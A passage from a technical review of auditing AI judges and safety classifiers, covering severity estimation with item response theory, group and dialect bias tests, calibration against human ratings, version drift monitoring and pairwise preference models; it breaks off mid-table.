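A severity estimate describes a model used with a particular prompt. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, putting genocide first and sentiment last, and most models then flagged less readily. The change was significant only for the four least capable judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). The reversal lowered their odds of giving a more hateful rating by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 reduces a 50% chance to 35%.

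The models answered all ten questions in one reply, so early answers could influence later ones. The reversed prompt also left out an example from the question on dehumanization, which may account for a little of the change.

Asking one question at a time avoids order effects. Severity changed by 0.18 logits or less for six of the eight models that the researchers retested this way. MiniMax M2.5's severity fell by 0.63 logits, a larger change than reversing the questions caused.

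A method for separating the effect of the prompt from the content comes from Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treat different versions of a prompt as the items of a test. The chance that a judge using version p gives content j a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here α is a slope, not a severity. The quality θ_j is the same for every version of the prompt, but each version has its own slope α and thresholds β. The researchers tested seven judges with an original prompt and three trivial variations that added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms.

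The audit checks two things before comparing a judge with people. First, the spread in θ among items that receive the same score should vary by no more than about 10% between the versions the judge saw. Second, at least 70% of the variation in the estimates of θ should reflect real differences rather than error. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but not for coherence.

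The next step is to compare the judge with people by checking whether its θ rises with the human scores. If it rises at a different rate, the judge may be measuring the same quality on a different scale, and rescaling could help. If it doesn't rise, the judge is probably measuring something else. Choi and colleagues found mostly the first pattern for text and the second for images.

Passing the consistency check doesn't show that a judge is fair, because θ is quality as measured by that judge. If a judge marks down answers about one group under every version of the prompt, the penalty becomes part of θ and the judge looks consistent. Choi and colleagues leave tests for such biases to future work.

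### Questions and target groups

The fourth step of the audit shows where a judge departs from its general severity. Sachdeva and Boudol first added a term for each of the 90 combinations of judge and question, and 30 of these terms were significant. All nine judges were more likely than expected to say that a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide.

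Two comments illustrate the difference. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people found it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models thought it called for violence, but 75% of people also saw a call for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions literally but apply the label "hate speech" broadly, perhaps because of safety training.

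An evaluator would not have detected this from the high agreement among the judges. On the hate speech question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861 among the judges and 0.662 among people, yet the judges' agreement with the median human answer was lower on this question than on any of the other nine.

To test for differences between target groups, the researchers used the larger set of 5,990 comments. With 14 groups and nine judges there were 126 terms, of which 82 were significant:

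| Target of the comment | Judges' tendency, allowing for their general severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged more readily than expected |
| Jewish people | Most flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Most flagged less readily |
| Black people | More capable models generally flagged less readily, less capable ones more readily |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms. A judge that flags comments about gay people less readily than its general severity predicts may still flag them more readily than people do. For example, if its general severity is −0.5 and the adjustment for these comments is +0.3, its severity for them is −0.2, and a negative value means it flags them more readily than people do.

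The 82 significant group terms could include very small effects, because some of the tests used almost 8,000 ratings. With that many yes/no ratings, the standard error is about 0.02 logits, so a difference of 0.04 logits would be significant at the 5% level. That is a tenth of the largest difference that the Educational Testing Service considers negligible on an exam. A question term based on 70 comments would have to be about 0.47 logits to be significant, so the 30 significant question terms may matter more in practice than many of the 82 group terms.

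The true standard errors are probably larger, because each reply contains ten related answers. The charts also mark terms as significant at p < 0.10, so chance alone would produce about nine significant terms among the 90 question terms and 13 among the 126 group terms. The researchers report no correction for this. Chance cannot explain the overall pattern, but an evaluator should be cautious about any single term and look at its size first.

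### When the human anchor is biased

The main objection to this audit is that human annotators have group sensitivities of their own, as the comparison of Black and white raters on the same corpus showed. If these sensitivities affect the anchored values of θ, a judge that departs from the human scale is not necessarily wrong.

Suppose the annotators as a whole underrate hatred of Muslims by 0.3 logits. Every such comment then has a θ that is 0.3 too low, and each judge seems to flag these comments 0.3 logits more readily than it should:

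| Judge | True lean toward flagging | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|
| A, which treats all groups alike | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, which shares the annotators' bias | −0.3 | 0 |
| C, which flags hatred of Muslims too readily | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Judge B passes the audit because it has the same bias as the annotators, while the unbiased judge A fails. An auditor cannot estimate the 0.3 offset from the ratings, but it is the same for every judge, so comparisons between judges remain valid. For example, judge C leans 0.2 logits further than judge A in both columns.

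An error in the anchor could therefore explain why all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, as could similar safety training. But an error in the anchor cannot explain why the models differ from each other on comments about Black people.

An evaluator can check how much the anchor matters by re-estimating θ from different annotators, such as members of the targeted group, and refitting the model. If a term changes sign, the finding depends on whose standard the evaluator uses. The new anchor is not neutral either, and it may be based on very few people. Precision is already a concern with the larger set, because some comments have only four human raters and the model treats their scores as exact.

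### Judges that agree equally well but grade differently

Similar differences in severity appear when language models grade essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For comparison, the study also used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters.

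The study shows how much two judges can differ while agreeing equally well with people. However, it looked at essay grades rather than safety ratings, and it could not test for bias between groups of students because the essays had no demographic information.

On average, Llama 3.3 70B graded the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 189 points below. Despite this 219-point difference, their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet, and the correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation does not change when a judge subtracts the same number of points from every essay, so it cannot detect severity.

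On the English essays, the most and least severe of the 11 judges (a twelfth was no longer available) differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as among the human raters.

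Averaging repeated grades does not remove a judge's severity. Most judges gave nearly the same grade each time, so the average of three was stable but just as far from the human score as a single grade.

Sunkavalli had written down the hypotheses before collecting the main data, and several of them failed:

- Correcting for severity was supposed to change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement statistic, well within what chance could produce. The test could only have detected reversals above about 0.11, so smaller ones remain possible.
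- Model updates were supposed to change severity without affecting agreement. In four of the five updates, agreement changed as well.
- Judges were supposed to be as accurate as a second trained rater. The best judge achieved this on only one of the four sets of English essays.

A fourth hypothesis was that judges let a general impression influence their separate scores more than trained human raters do. The planned comparison seemed to support this, but it used different essays for the judges and the human raters. When Sunkavalli compared the two groups on the same essays, the difference reversed, and the paper leaves the question open.

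### What calibration can correct

If people have graded some of the same essays, the evaluator can work out a judge's average error and subtract it. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used for the calibration:

| Calibration | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average error, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract the average error, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Subtract the average error, from 100 essays | 160 |
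| Fit a straight line, from 100 essays | 154 |
| Match the two score distributions, from 100 essays | 178 |

Ten essays provide most of the benefit. Matching the distributions does worse than the simpler methods because it fits the noise in a small sample. Even the best method leaves an error of 154 points, because a judge's scores still differ from the human scores on particular essays. Some of that remaining error comes from errors in the human scores.

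This matters most at a pass mark. With a threshold of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 essays cut that to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% that had failing human scores, so it still made the wrong decision on about one essay in four. A safety evaluation that reports the share of answers above some threshold could have the same problem.

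Subtracting one number also works only if the judge is equally strict with good and bad work. On average, the judges graded the weakest Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest 216 points below. Part of this difference is regression to the mean, because some of the highest human scores were partly luck, and a second grader would usually score those essays lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges were still relatively harsher on strong essays in two of the four sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth the judges were relatively harsher on weak essays.

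A calibration also may not transfer to a new rating form. For some judges, replacing five separate criteria with one overall score changed severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores on the same essays. An evaluator should calibrate a safety judge with the same kind of content and the same rating form that the evaluation will use.

The study of news summaries by Cong and colleagues shows another limit. The human panel's estimates of summary quality correlated with the language models' estimates at 0.37. The researchers then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from the Rasch model's predictions. These distances correlated at only 0.09 to 0.15 between the two panels, so the cases that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for the language models.

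Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for these leftover errors stayed at 0.09. Noise probably lowers the second correlation, since each human value averages only a few ratings. Still, correcting for severity would not have identified the summaries that a person should check.

### Repeating the audit after an update

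A new version of a model can have a very different severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Portuguese essays, and all five shifts were larger than chance could explain:

| Change of version | Shift in average grade (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
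| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have seemed to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version separately removed this false decline. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but reliably detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The provider also cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that version could not be used to grade the English essays.

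Severity isn't the only thing that can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, using models that score research proposals:

| What changes | How the evaluator can tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The zero point | Scores move but keep their order | Recalibrate |
| The order | Rankings change more than when the same version scores twice | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
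| The resolution | Most scores fall on a single value | Do not use the new version |

Mistral Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote specific comments about each one. Gemma showed a change of order. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Across all proposals, the shift was only 0.11 and not significant, so an evaluator who checked only a single overall severity would have missed these differences.

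Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of the model on a fixed set of human-checked items, using about 200 calls. The choice of items affects the measured difference in strictness. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool. Calibrating on the selected proposals reduced the versions' disagreement on pass/fail decisions from 33% to 19%.

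#### Has the judge changed, or the model it rates?

When a model's safety score falls, either the model has become less safe or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these two causes by having the judge regularly score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the model under evaluation cannot affect these items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

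Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge scored one of 200 fixed items at every fifth step, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on either dataset.

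Repeated checks with an ordinary significance test are unreliable because each check is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's data, testing at the 5% level after each new score gave a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot-answer runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like betting. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and uses each new score to bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 and raises a false alarm is at most 1%. Li runs ten such series of bets, one in each direction for each of five rating criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks the results.

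Fixed items can become outdated, and they provide little evidence of how a judge handles new kinds of content. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) therefore used human labels for a fresh sample of about 300 texts each week and checked newly added content separately. In a large trial, the judge's agreement with the majority label stayed within the range of individual human raters every week.

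An audit for group bias needs more items than either kind of check. Suppose 200 fixed comments are spread evenly over 14 target groups, and the judge gives each comment one yes/no rating before an update and one after. With n comments, the standard error of the change in severity is about √(8/n), which is 0.2 logits for all 200 comments but 0.75 for the 14 or so about any one group. If the new version is 0.5 logits stricter with comments about one group and 0.5 logits more lenient with comments about another, its overall severity stays the same, and each group's change is smaller than its standard error.

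Using 200 comments per group would solve this and would cost about $12 for 2,800 ratings at the prices Sunkavalli paid. The evaluator can find out whether the judge has changed by comparing the new version's ratings with the old version's, and needs human labels only to decide which version is closer to the human standard.

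## Testing for dialect bias with paired texts

An audit that relies on human ratings inherits the raters' biases. An evaluator testing for dialect bias can avoid this by writing the same content in Standard American English and in African American English, then having a judge rate both versions. If the content is the same, a systematic difference between the ratings must come from the wording or the judge's response to it.

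Statistical matching uses texts that nobody wrote to be comparable, and it can fail to show whether a model is biased. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a language model graded 12,100 English essays by writers with 11 first languages. Its grades differed by first language even among essays in the same proficiency band. But there are only three bands, so some groups may have written better essays within each band. The data cannot show whether this or a biased model explains the difference.

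### What a pair measures

For a pair of texts with the same content n, rated "safe" or "unsafe" by judge j, the model is

log-odds of "safe" = θ_n − α_j − γ_j × dialect

where "dialect" is 0 for the Standard American English version and 1 for the African American English version. The content's safety θ_n is the same in both versions, and α_j is the judge's general severity. The new term γ_j is the judge's dialect penalty, which is how many logits stricter the judge becomes when the same content appears in African American English. A negative γ_j means the judge is more lenient with the dialect.

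Suppose two judges rate answers with θ = 1:

| | Judge 1, strict on everything | Judge 2, strict only on dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (α) | 1 | 0 |
| Dialect penalty (γ) | 0 | 1 |
| Approves in Standard American English | 50% | 73% |
| Approves in African American English | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who saw only the African American English answers could not tell these judges apart. If the evaluator saw all the answers but estimated only one overall severity for each judge, they would rate judge 1 as stricter and miss judge 2's bias.

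To estimate γ, the evaluator counts the pairs in which a judge gave the two versions different verdicts. If judge 2 rates 200 pairs, it should approve only the Standard American English version of about 73 and only the African American English version of about 27. The estimate is ln(73/27) = 0.99, with a standard error of √(1/73 + 1/27) = 0.23. The other 100 pairs, where both versions got the same verdict, do not affect the estimate. This is the Mantel-Haenszel method with each pair as its own band. Since θ cancels within a pair, the pairs can range from very safe to very unsafe. McNemar's test, which many paired studies use, checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

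A reliable judge changes few verdicts, so the test can need many pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a γ of 0.43 logits, the lower boundary for intermediate DIF on an exam, the test needs about 180 changed verdicts. If the judge changes its verdict on 15% of pairs, that requires about 1,200 pairs.

Because θ is equal in both versions of a pair by design, the evaluator can measure even a penalty that every judge applies to every African American English answer, which item tests could not do. The evaluator must still assume, without evidence from the data, that the rewriting left the content's safety unchanged. Clumsy rewriting that makes all the judges equally stricter would raise every γ by the same amount, much as a biased human anchor does.

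### Rewriting the prompt or the answer

When an evaluator rewrites a prompt, the model under test writes a new answer, so a difference in ratings can come from the model's behavior, the judge, or both.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) rewrote only the instruction before a fixed task. Two open-weight models refused less often when the instruction was in dialect. However, the African American English instruction also opened with a greeting and a request for help, which the plain control instruction lacked. This friendlier wording could explain some of the drop in refusals.

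Tasks whose answers software can check need no judge. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight models about 1,200 reasoning problems in both dialects. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in Standard American English and 88.0% in African American English. All eight models did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Speakers of African American English wrote the original rewrites, so software artefacts are a less likely explanation. Like the tests on translated benchmarks, this shows a difference in capability, not in safety.

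If the evaluator instead rewrites only the text to be judged, the comparison measures the judge, not the model under test. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small language models rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties from ten language groups. On average, the models' accuracy differed by less than four points between a standard variety and its dialects, but the models matched the human labels only about 49% of the time.

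Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a dialect penalty. For example, a judge could get 50 of 100 statements right in each dialect but make different errors on the rest. In Standard American English it overestimates the toxicity of 20 statements and underestimates that of 30, while in African American English it overestimates 45 and underestimates 5. The judge is much stricter on African American English, so an evaluator should compare the scores themselves, including the direction of the errors.

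### Separating the model from the judge

A two-by-two design measures both effects:

1. Give the model each prompt in both dialects and collect its answers.
2. Write every answer in both dialects.
3. Have the judge rate all the versions, always showing it the Standard American English prompt so that the prompt's dialect can affect only the model.

Suppose that prompting the model in African American English makes its answers 0.4 logits less safe, and that the judge has a dialect penalty of 0.5:

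| | Judge sees the answer in Standard American English | Judge sees the answer in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted in Standard American English | 82% (1.5 logits) | 73% (1.0) |
| Model prompted in African American English | 75% (1.1) | 65% (0.6) |

The model's effect is 0.4 logits down either column, and the judge's effect is 0.5 logits across either row. If the model answers in the dialect of the prompt, an evaluator without this design might compare only 82% with 65% and attribute the full 0.9 logits to the model.

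The effects may not add up this neatly. If the bottom-right figure were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the judge would be penalizing dialect more heavily in answers to African American English prompts. The evaluator would then have to report the judge's penalty separately for each row.

#### An example from image safety

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, separated the two kinds of effect in image generation. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image prompts in five dialects. The harmfulness of the images from an unfiltered generator hardly changed with the dialect of the prompt. The safety filters, which act as judges of the prompts, changed much more. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter flagged in Standard American English and in African American English:

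| Filter | Harmless prompts | Shift in logits | Harmful prompts | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% to 32.4% | 0.95 | 71.6% to 88.1% | 1.08 |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% to 8.1% | 0.80 | 37.3% to 52.4% | 0.62 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% to 0.1% | Too few flags | 30.0% to 26.9% | −0.15 |

The first two filters flag both harmless and harmful prompts more often in African American English. The shift in logits is similar for both kinds of prompt, so a single γ describes these filters well. OpenAI's filter shifts slightly in the opposite direction and lets through more harmful prompts in the dialect. Averaging the three filters would hide the fact that speakers of the dialect face two different problems.

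Chicano English affected NSFW-T differently. It raised the flag rate on harmless prompts from 15.6% to 43.8%, or 1.4 logits, but raised the rate on harmful prompts by only 0.2 logits. The filter became worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is non-uniform DIF. A single γ would misdescribe this effect, so an evaluator should include both safe and unsafe content in the pairs.

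### Seventeen reward models

The study by Mire and colleagues shows how much the results can depend on the way researchers make the pairs. In their first test, they took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote all the text in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 reward models. The individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points.

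That result shows that reward models are worse at ranking answers in African American English, but it does not measure γ. A reward model that subtracted the same amount from both answers' scores would still rank them in the same order.

The second test compared the scores directly. The researchers calculated an effect size d, the average score difference in units of standard deviation, with positive values meaning a preference for Standard American English. They did this for the machine-rewritten answers and for a separate collection of 2,365 human-written pairs:

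| | Machine-rewritten pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | Standard American English | African American English |
| Kind of text | Chatbot answers | Mostly tweets, with no prompt |
| Range of d | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Models that significantly preferred Standard American English | 17 | 6 |
| Models that significantly preferred African American English | 0 | 9 |

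The large, uniform preference in the first column disappears in the second. Mire and colleagues suggest this is partly because tweets without prompts are unlike the text that reward models normally score. Rewriting artefacts are another likely reason, especially since the two collections were rewritten in opposite directions. Any damage from rewriting falls on the African American English version in the first collection and on the Standard American English version in the second.

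An evaluator can use this to separate the two effects. If γ is the dialect penalty and ω is the penalty for being a rewrite, pairs that start from Standard American English measure γ + ω, and pairs that start from African American English measure γ − ω. The average of the two results is γ, and half the difference is ω. Over the 17 models, d averaged 0.68 for the first collection and −0.07 for the second, which would give a dialect penalty of about 0.3 and a rewriting penalty of about 0.4. These figures are only illustrative, because the collections also differ in content and rewriting quality. A proper test would use the same kind of text and the same rewriting method in both directions.

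#### Penalizing dialect or penalizing a mismatch?

A third test by Mire and colleagues used a two-by-two design, with prompts and answers each in both dialects. This design separates two possible preferences of the judge, one for Standard American English and one for answers that match the dialect of the prompt. It does not measure how a model under test behaves, because the researchers fixed the answers in advance.

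The reward models preferred Standard American English answers by an average of 0.62 standard deviations after Standard American English prompts and 0.57 after African American English prompts. The second figure would have been much smaller or negative if the models had strongly preferred answers in the prompt's dialect, so matching the dialect hardly mattered. Training a chatbot with these reward models would therefore probably encourage it to answer in Standard American English whatever dialect the user writes in. However, all of these answers were machine-rewritten, so the size of the preference is as uncertain as in the second test.

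### Checking the rewriting

Some artefacts are easy to see. Mire and colleagues quote a rewritten answer that contains "uploat" for "upload", because the software also changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard gained the phrase "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its NSFW-T toxicity score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The added word "sick", which is not a feature of African American English grammar, may have contributed to that rise.

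Software can usually apply each rule accurately and still produce many flawed texts. In the validation of one of the tools that Mire and colleagues used, three speakers of the dialect found each grammatical rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. If a text contains ten changes, each with a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, and the errors are independent, all ten will be acceptable only 41% of the time.

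#### Typing errors and back-translation

To check whether filters flag unusual text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the original prompts until the altered prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, measured by a numerical summary of each text. NSFW-T's flag rate on harmless prompts changed by less than half a percentage point. This rules out a general reaction to unusual text for that filter, but not a reaction to particular words that GPT-5.4 added. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) similarly found that the predictability of the text explained only part of the bias in judges that compare answers in different languages.

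Kim and colleagues also translated the dialect prompts back into Standard American English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity. Back-translation can catch a changed meaning, but it may remove stylistic exaggerations that affected the filter.

#### A second version in the same dialect

Another control compares two African American English versions of the same text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides 17,479 tweets, each with a version translated into Standard American English and back. The labels are for sentiment, not safety. The first column below is published. The second is approximate because it is estimated from the published agreement rates, one of which comes from a smaller sample.

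| Model | Same label across dialects | Same label for both African American English versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 85% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 95% |
| Mistral | 80% | 92% |
| Phi-3 | 78% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 53% |

For the first four models, changing a tweet's dialect alters far more labels than rewording it in the same dialect, which is good evidence of a dialect effect. For the last two, rewording alone alters almost as many labels, so most of their label changes across dialects probably reflect unstable labeling.

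The paper draws a stronger conclusion because it reports that 82% to 95% of the disagreement between dialects remains when the analysis includes only tweets whose two African American English versions got the same label. But an unstable model will often give two versions the same label by chance, so this filter does not remove the instability.

#### Asking speakers of the dialect

Speakers of the dialect should check whether both versions mean the same thing, whether each sounds like something a person would write, and whether they would give both the same safety rating. The last question tests most directly whether θ is equal for the two versions. For the machine rewrites, Mire and colleagues relied on earlier checks of the software, which found that its output preserved meaning well but sounded only moderately natural. They assumed that the rewriting would not change which answers people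 preferred.

Kim and colleagues had no speakers of the dialect check their prompts. For the tweet collection, three speakers on the research team checked 2,000 examples without seeing the models' labels. All three agreed with one another about meaning 91.3% of the time, but about the naturalness of the back-translated version only 79.6% of the time. None of them came from the South, and three people cannot represent a dialect with over 30 million speakers.

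Real tweets avoid some artefacts but provide little evidence about how people write to a chatbot. Several studies take their human-written pairs from the same 2,019 tweets, and the larger collection draws on the same corpus as those tweets, so the studies are less independent than their number suggests. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that the dialect model built from this corpus inferred a tweet's dialect from location data.

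Once the pairs pass these checks, the evaluator can change one grammatical feature at a time to find what triggers a penalty. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) examines individual grammar rules this way for multiple-choice questions. In the tweet collection, all six models preferred Standard American English most strongly for posts with clause-level features, such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

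### A bias that changes direction

Mire and colleagues' results with machine-rewritten answers suggest a consistent bias against African American English. Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored 1,200 pairs of a reasoning problem and its correct answer, with only the dialect of the problem changed.

Eight of the ten models had a significant preference. Five scored the answer higher after a Standard American English problem and three after an African American English problem. One of the eight preferences was barely significant (p ≈ 0.04) and would not remain so after a Bonferroni correction. The effect sizes work out at −0.31 to 0.42, far below the values for Mire and colleagues' machine-rewritten answers.

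The direction also changed with the task and with the model that training started from. On average, the reward models favored Standard American English for programming problems and African American English for logic and planning, with no significant preference for mathematics. Ai2, a research institute, built one reward model from a basic version of Llama 8B and another from an instruction-tuned version. The first favored Standard American English by 0.41 points on its scale, and the second favored African American English by 0.19. Subtracting a fixed dialect correction from every score would therefore make some results worse.

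These findings are compatible with those of Mire and colleagues because the two studies changed different parts of the input. Yang varied the dialect of the prompt and held the answer fixed. If a reward model lowers the score of every answer to an African American English prompt by the same amount, the ranking of those answers stays the same. The shift matters when an evaluator compares average scores between prompts or requires a minimum score.

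Yang also scored words and word fragments in isolation. Those found only in the dialect texts got higher scores on average than those found only in the Standard American English texts. An evaluator cannot predict how a reward model will score a whole answer from the scores it gives single words.

### What telling raters about the dialect changes

Concern about dialect in safety ratings goes back to research on human raters. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a 2019 paper by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive.

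In an experiment also reported in the 2019 paper, raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This design reverses that of paired texts by keeping the words the same and changing only the raters' information. The result shows that part of the problem lay in how raters interpreted the tweets. It can't be used to estimate γ, which would require ratings of the same content in Standard American English. Some raters may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

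Paired texts add the missing comparison. Newer work suggests that language models respond differently than people did when told a text's dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 human-written pairs on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias against African American English. The models rated traits, not safety, but the result is a reason to test such an instruction before adding it to a safety judge's prompt.

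### Has anyone run a formal DIF test?

No study published by late 2026 appears to have applied a formal DIF test to dialect in safety ratings. Dhar and colleagues tested languages, and Sachdeva and Boudol tested the groups that comments target. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied Rasch analysis to chatbot safety ratings but examined the race of the raters.

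The nearest proposal, *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026), describes a system for checking language models that grade students' work. The system hides each student's group from the judge, then matches answers on human-rated competence and compares the judge's scores across groups. It also tests the judge on pairs of equally competent answers in different dialects, but does not let a judge pass on the basis of synthetic pairs. The abstract reports no results.

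A formal test on safety ratings could treat each pair as an item and add one term to the model:

log-odds of "safe" = θ_n − α_j − (γ_j + δ_n) × dialect

Here δ_n is the extra effect of dialect in pair n, shared by all judges. The evaluator sets the average δ to zero, so any artefact common to all the pairs remains part of γ. But a pair with an unusually large δ probably has a bad rewrite or contains a feature that many judges misread, so speakers of the dialect could inspect it.

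Such a test needs more judges than any of these studies used. With yes/no ratings from 17 judges, the standard error of δ for one pair is about 0.7 logits. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,843 pairs, only a shift of almost 3 logits would be significant. With 100 independent judges, the threshold would fall to about 1.2 logits, but models from the same few developers are not independent.

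## Handling comparisons between two answers

Much of the data that developers use to train and rank language models comes from people who see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, without rating either. A rater's general severity doesn't affect this choice, but differences in taste between groups of raters still do.

The usual model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

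P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, θ is the quality of an answer or, on a leaderboard, of the language model that wrote it. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Zermelo first documented the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

The formula is the Rasch formula with a second answer in place of the item. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, explains the connection. A rater who judges one answer compares it with a personal standard. A rater who judges two answers compares them with each other, so the standard cancels:

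(θ_A − α) − (θ_B − α) = θ_A − θ_B

Suppose θ is 1 for answer A and 0.2 for answer B. A lenient rater (α = −1) approves A 88% of the time and B 77% of the time, while a strict rater (α = 1) approves them 50% and 31% of the time. Both raters prefer A 69% of the time when asked to choose between the two. Andrich shows that separate ratings can give the same result if an evaluator keeps only the cases in which a rater approved exactly one of the two answers. The approved answer in those cases is A 69% of the time, whatever the rater's severity.

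The drawback of comparisons is that they don't measure absolute quality. If both answers explain how to build a weapon, the rater still picks one as better.

Raters can also differ in how sharply they distinguish good answers from bad ones, and this difference does not cancel out in a comparison. A group with half the usual slope would prefer A only 60% of the time. Careless raters therefore seem to have weaker preferences of every kind, which an evaluator could mistake for a difference in taste.

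### Position and taste

Two other influences remain: a preference for the answer in one position, and a preference for features such as length, tone or dialect. The extended model for a rater from group g is

log-odds of choosing A = θ_A − θ_B + πs + β_g(x_A − x_B)

The position term π is the advantage of appearing first, with s = 1 if A comes first and s = −1 if B does. The variables x_A and x_B are the amounts of some feature in the two answers, and β_g is how strongly the group favors that feature. The model can include a β_g term for each feature and let π differ between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly allows each evaluator to have an implicit preference for items from one group.

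Only differences between the two answers matter, so a dialect penalty cancels when both answers are in the same dialect.

Position seems to have little effect on people's choices. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare anonymous models. The model in the first position won 49.94% of the time. Position can affect language-model judges much more. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), it decided between 8% and 84% of a judge's choices, with a median of 40%. Showing every pair in both orders keeps position from favoring either answer, but the choices it decides still pull the measured win rate toward 50%. If position decides 40% of the choices and A wins 80% of the rest, A's measured win rate is 68%.

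Taste is harder to deal with because nobody can balance it by swapping the answers. Suppose group 1 favors the longer of two answers by 0.5 logits and group 2 doesn't care about length. The table shows how often the longer answer wins:

| Panel | Answers equally good | Shorter answer better by 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 62.2% | 57.4% |
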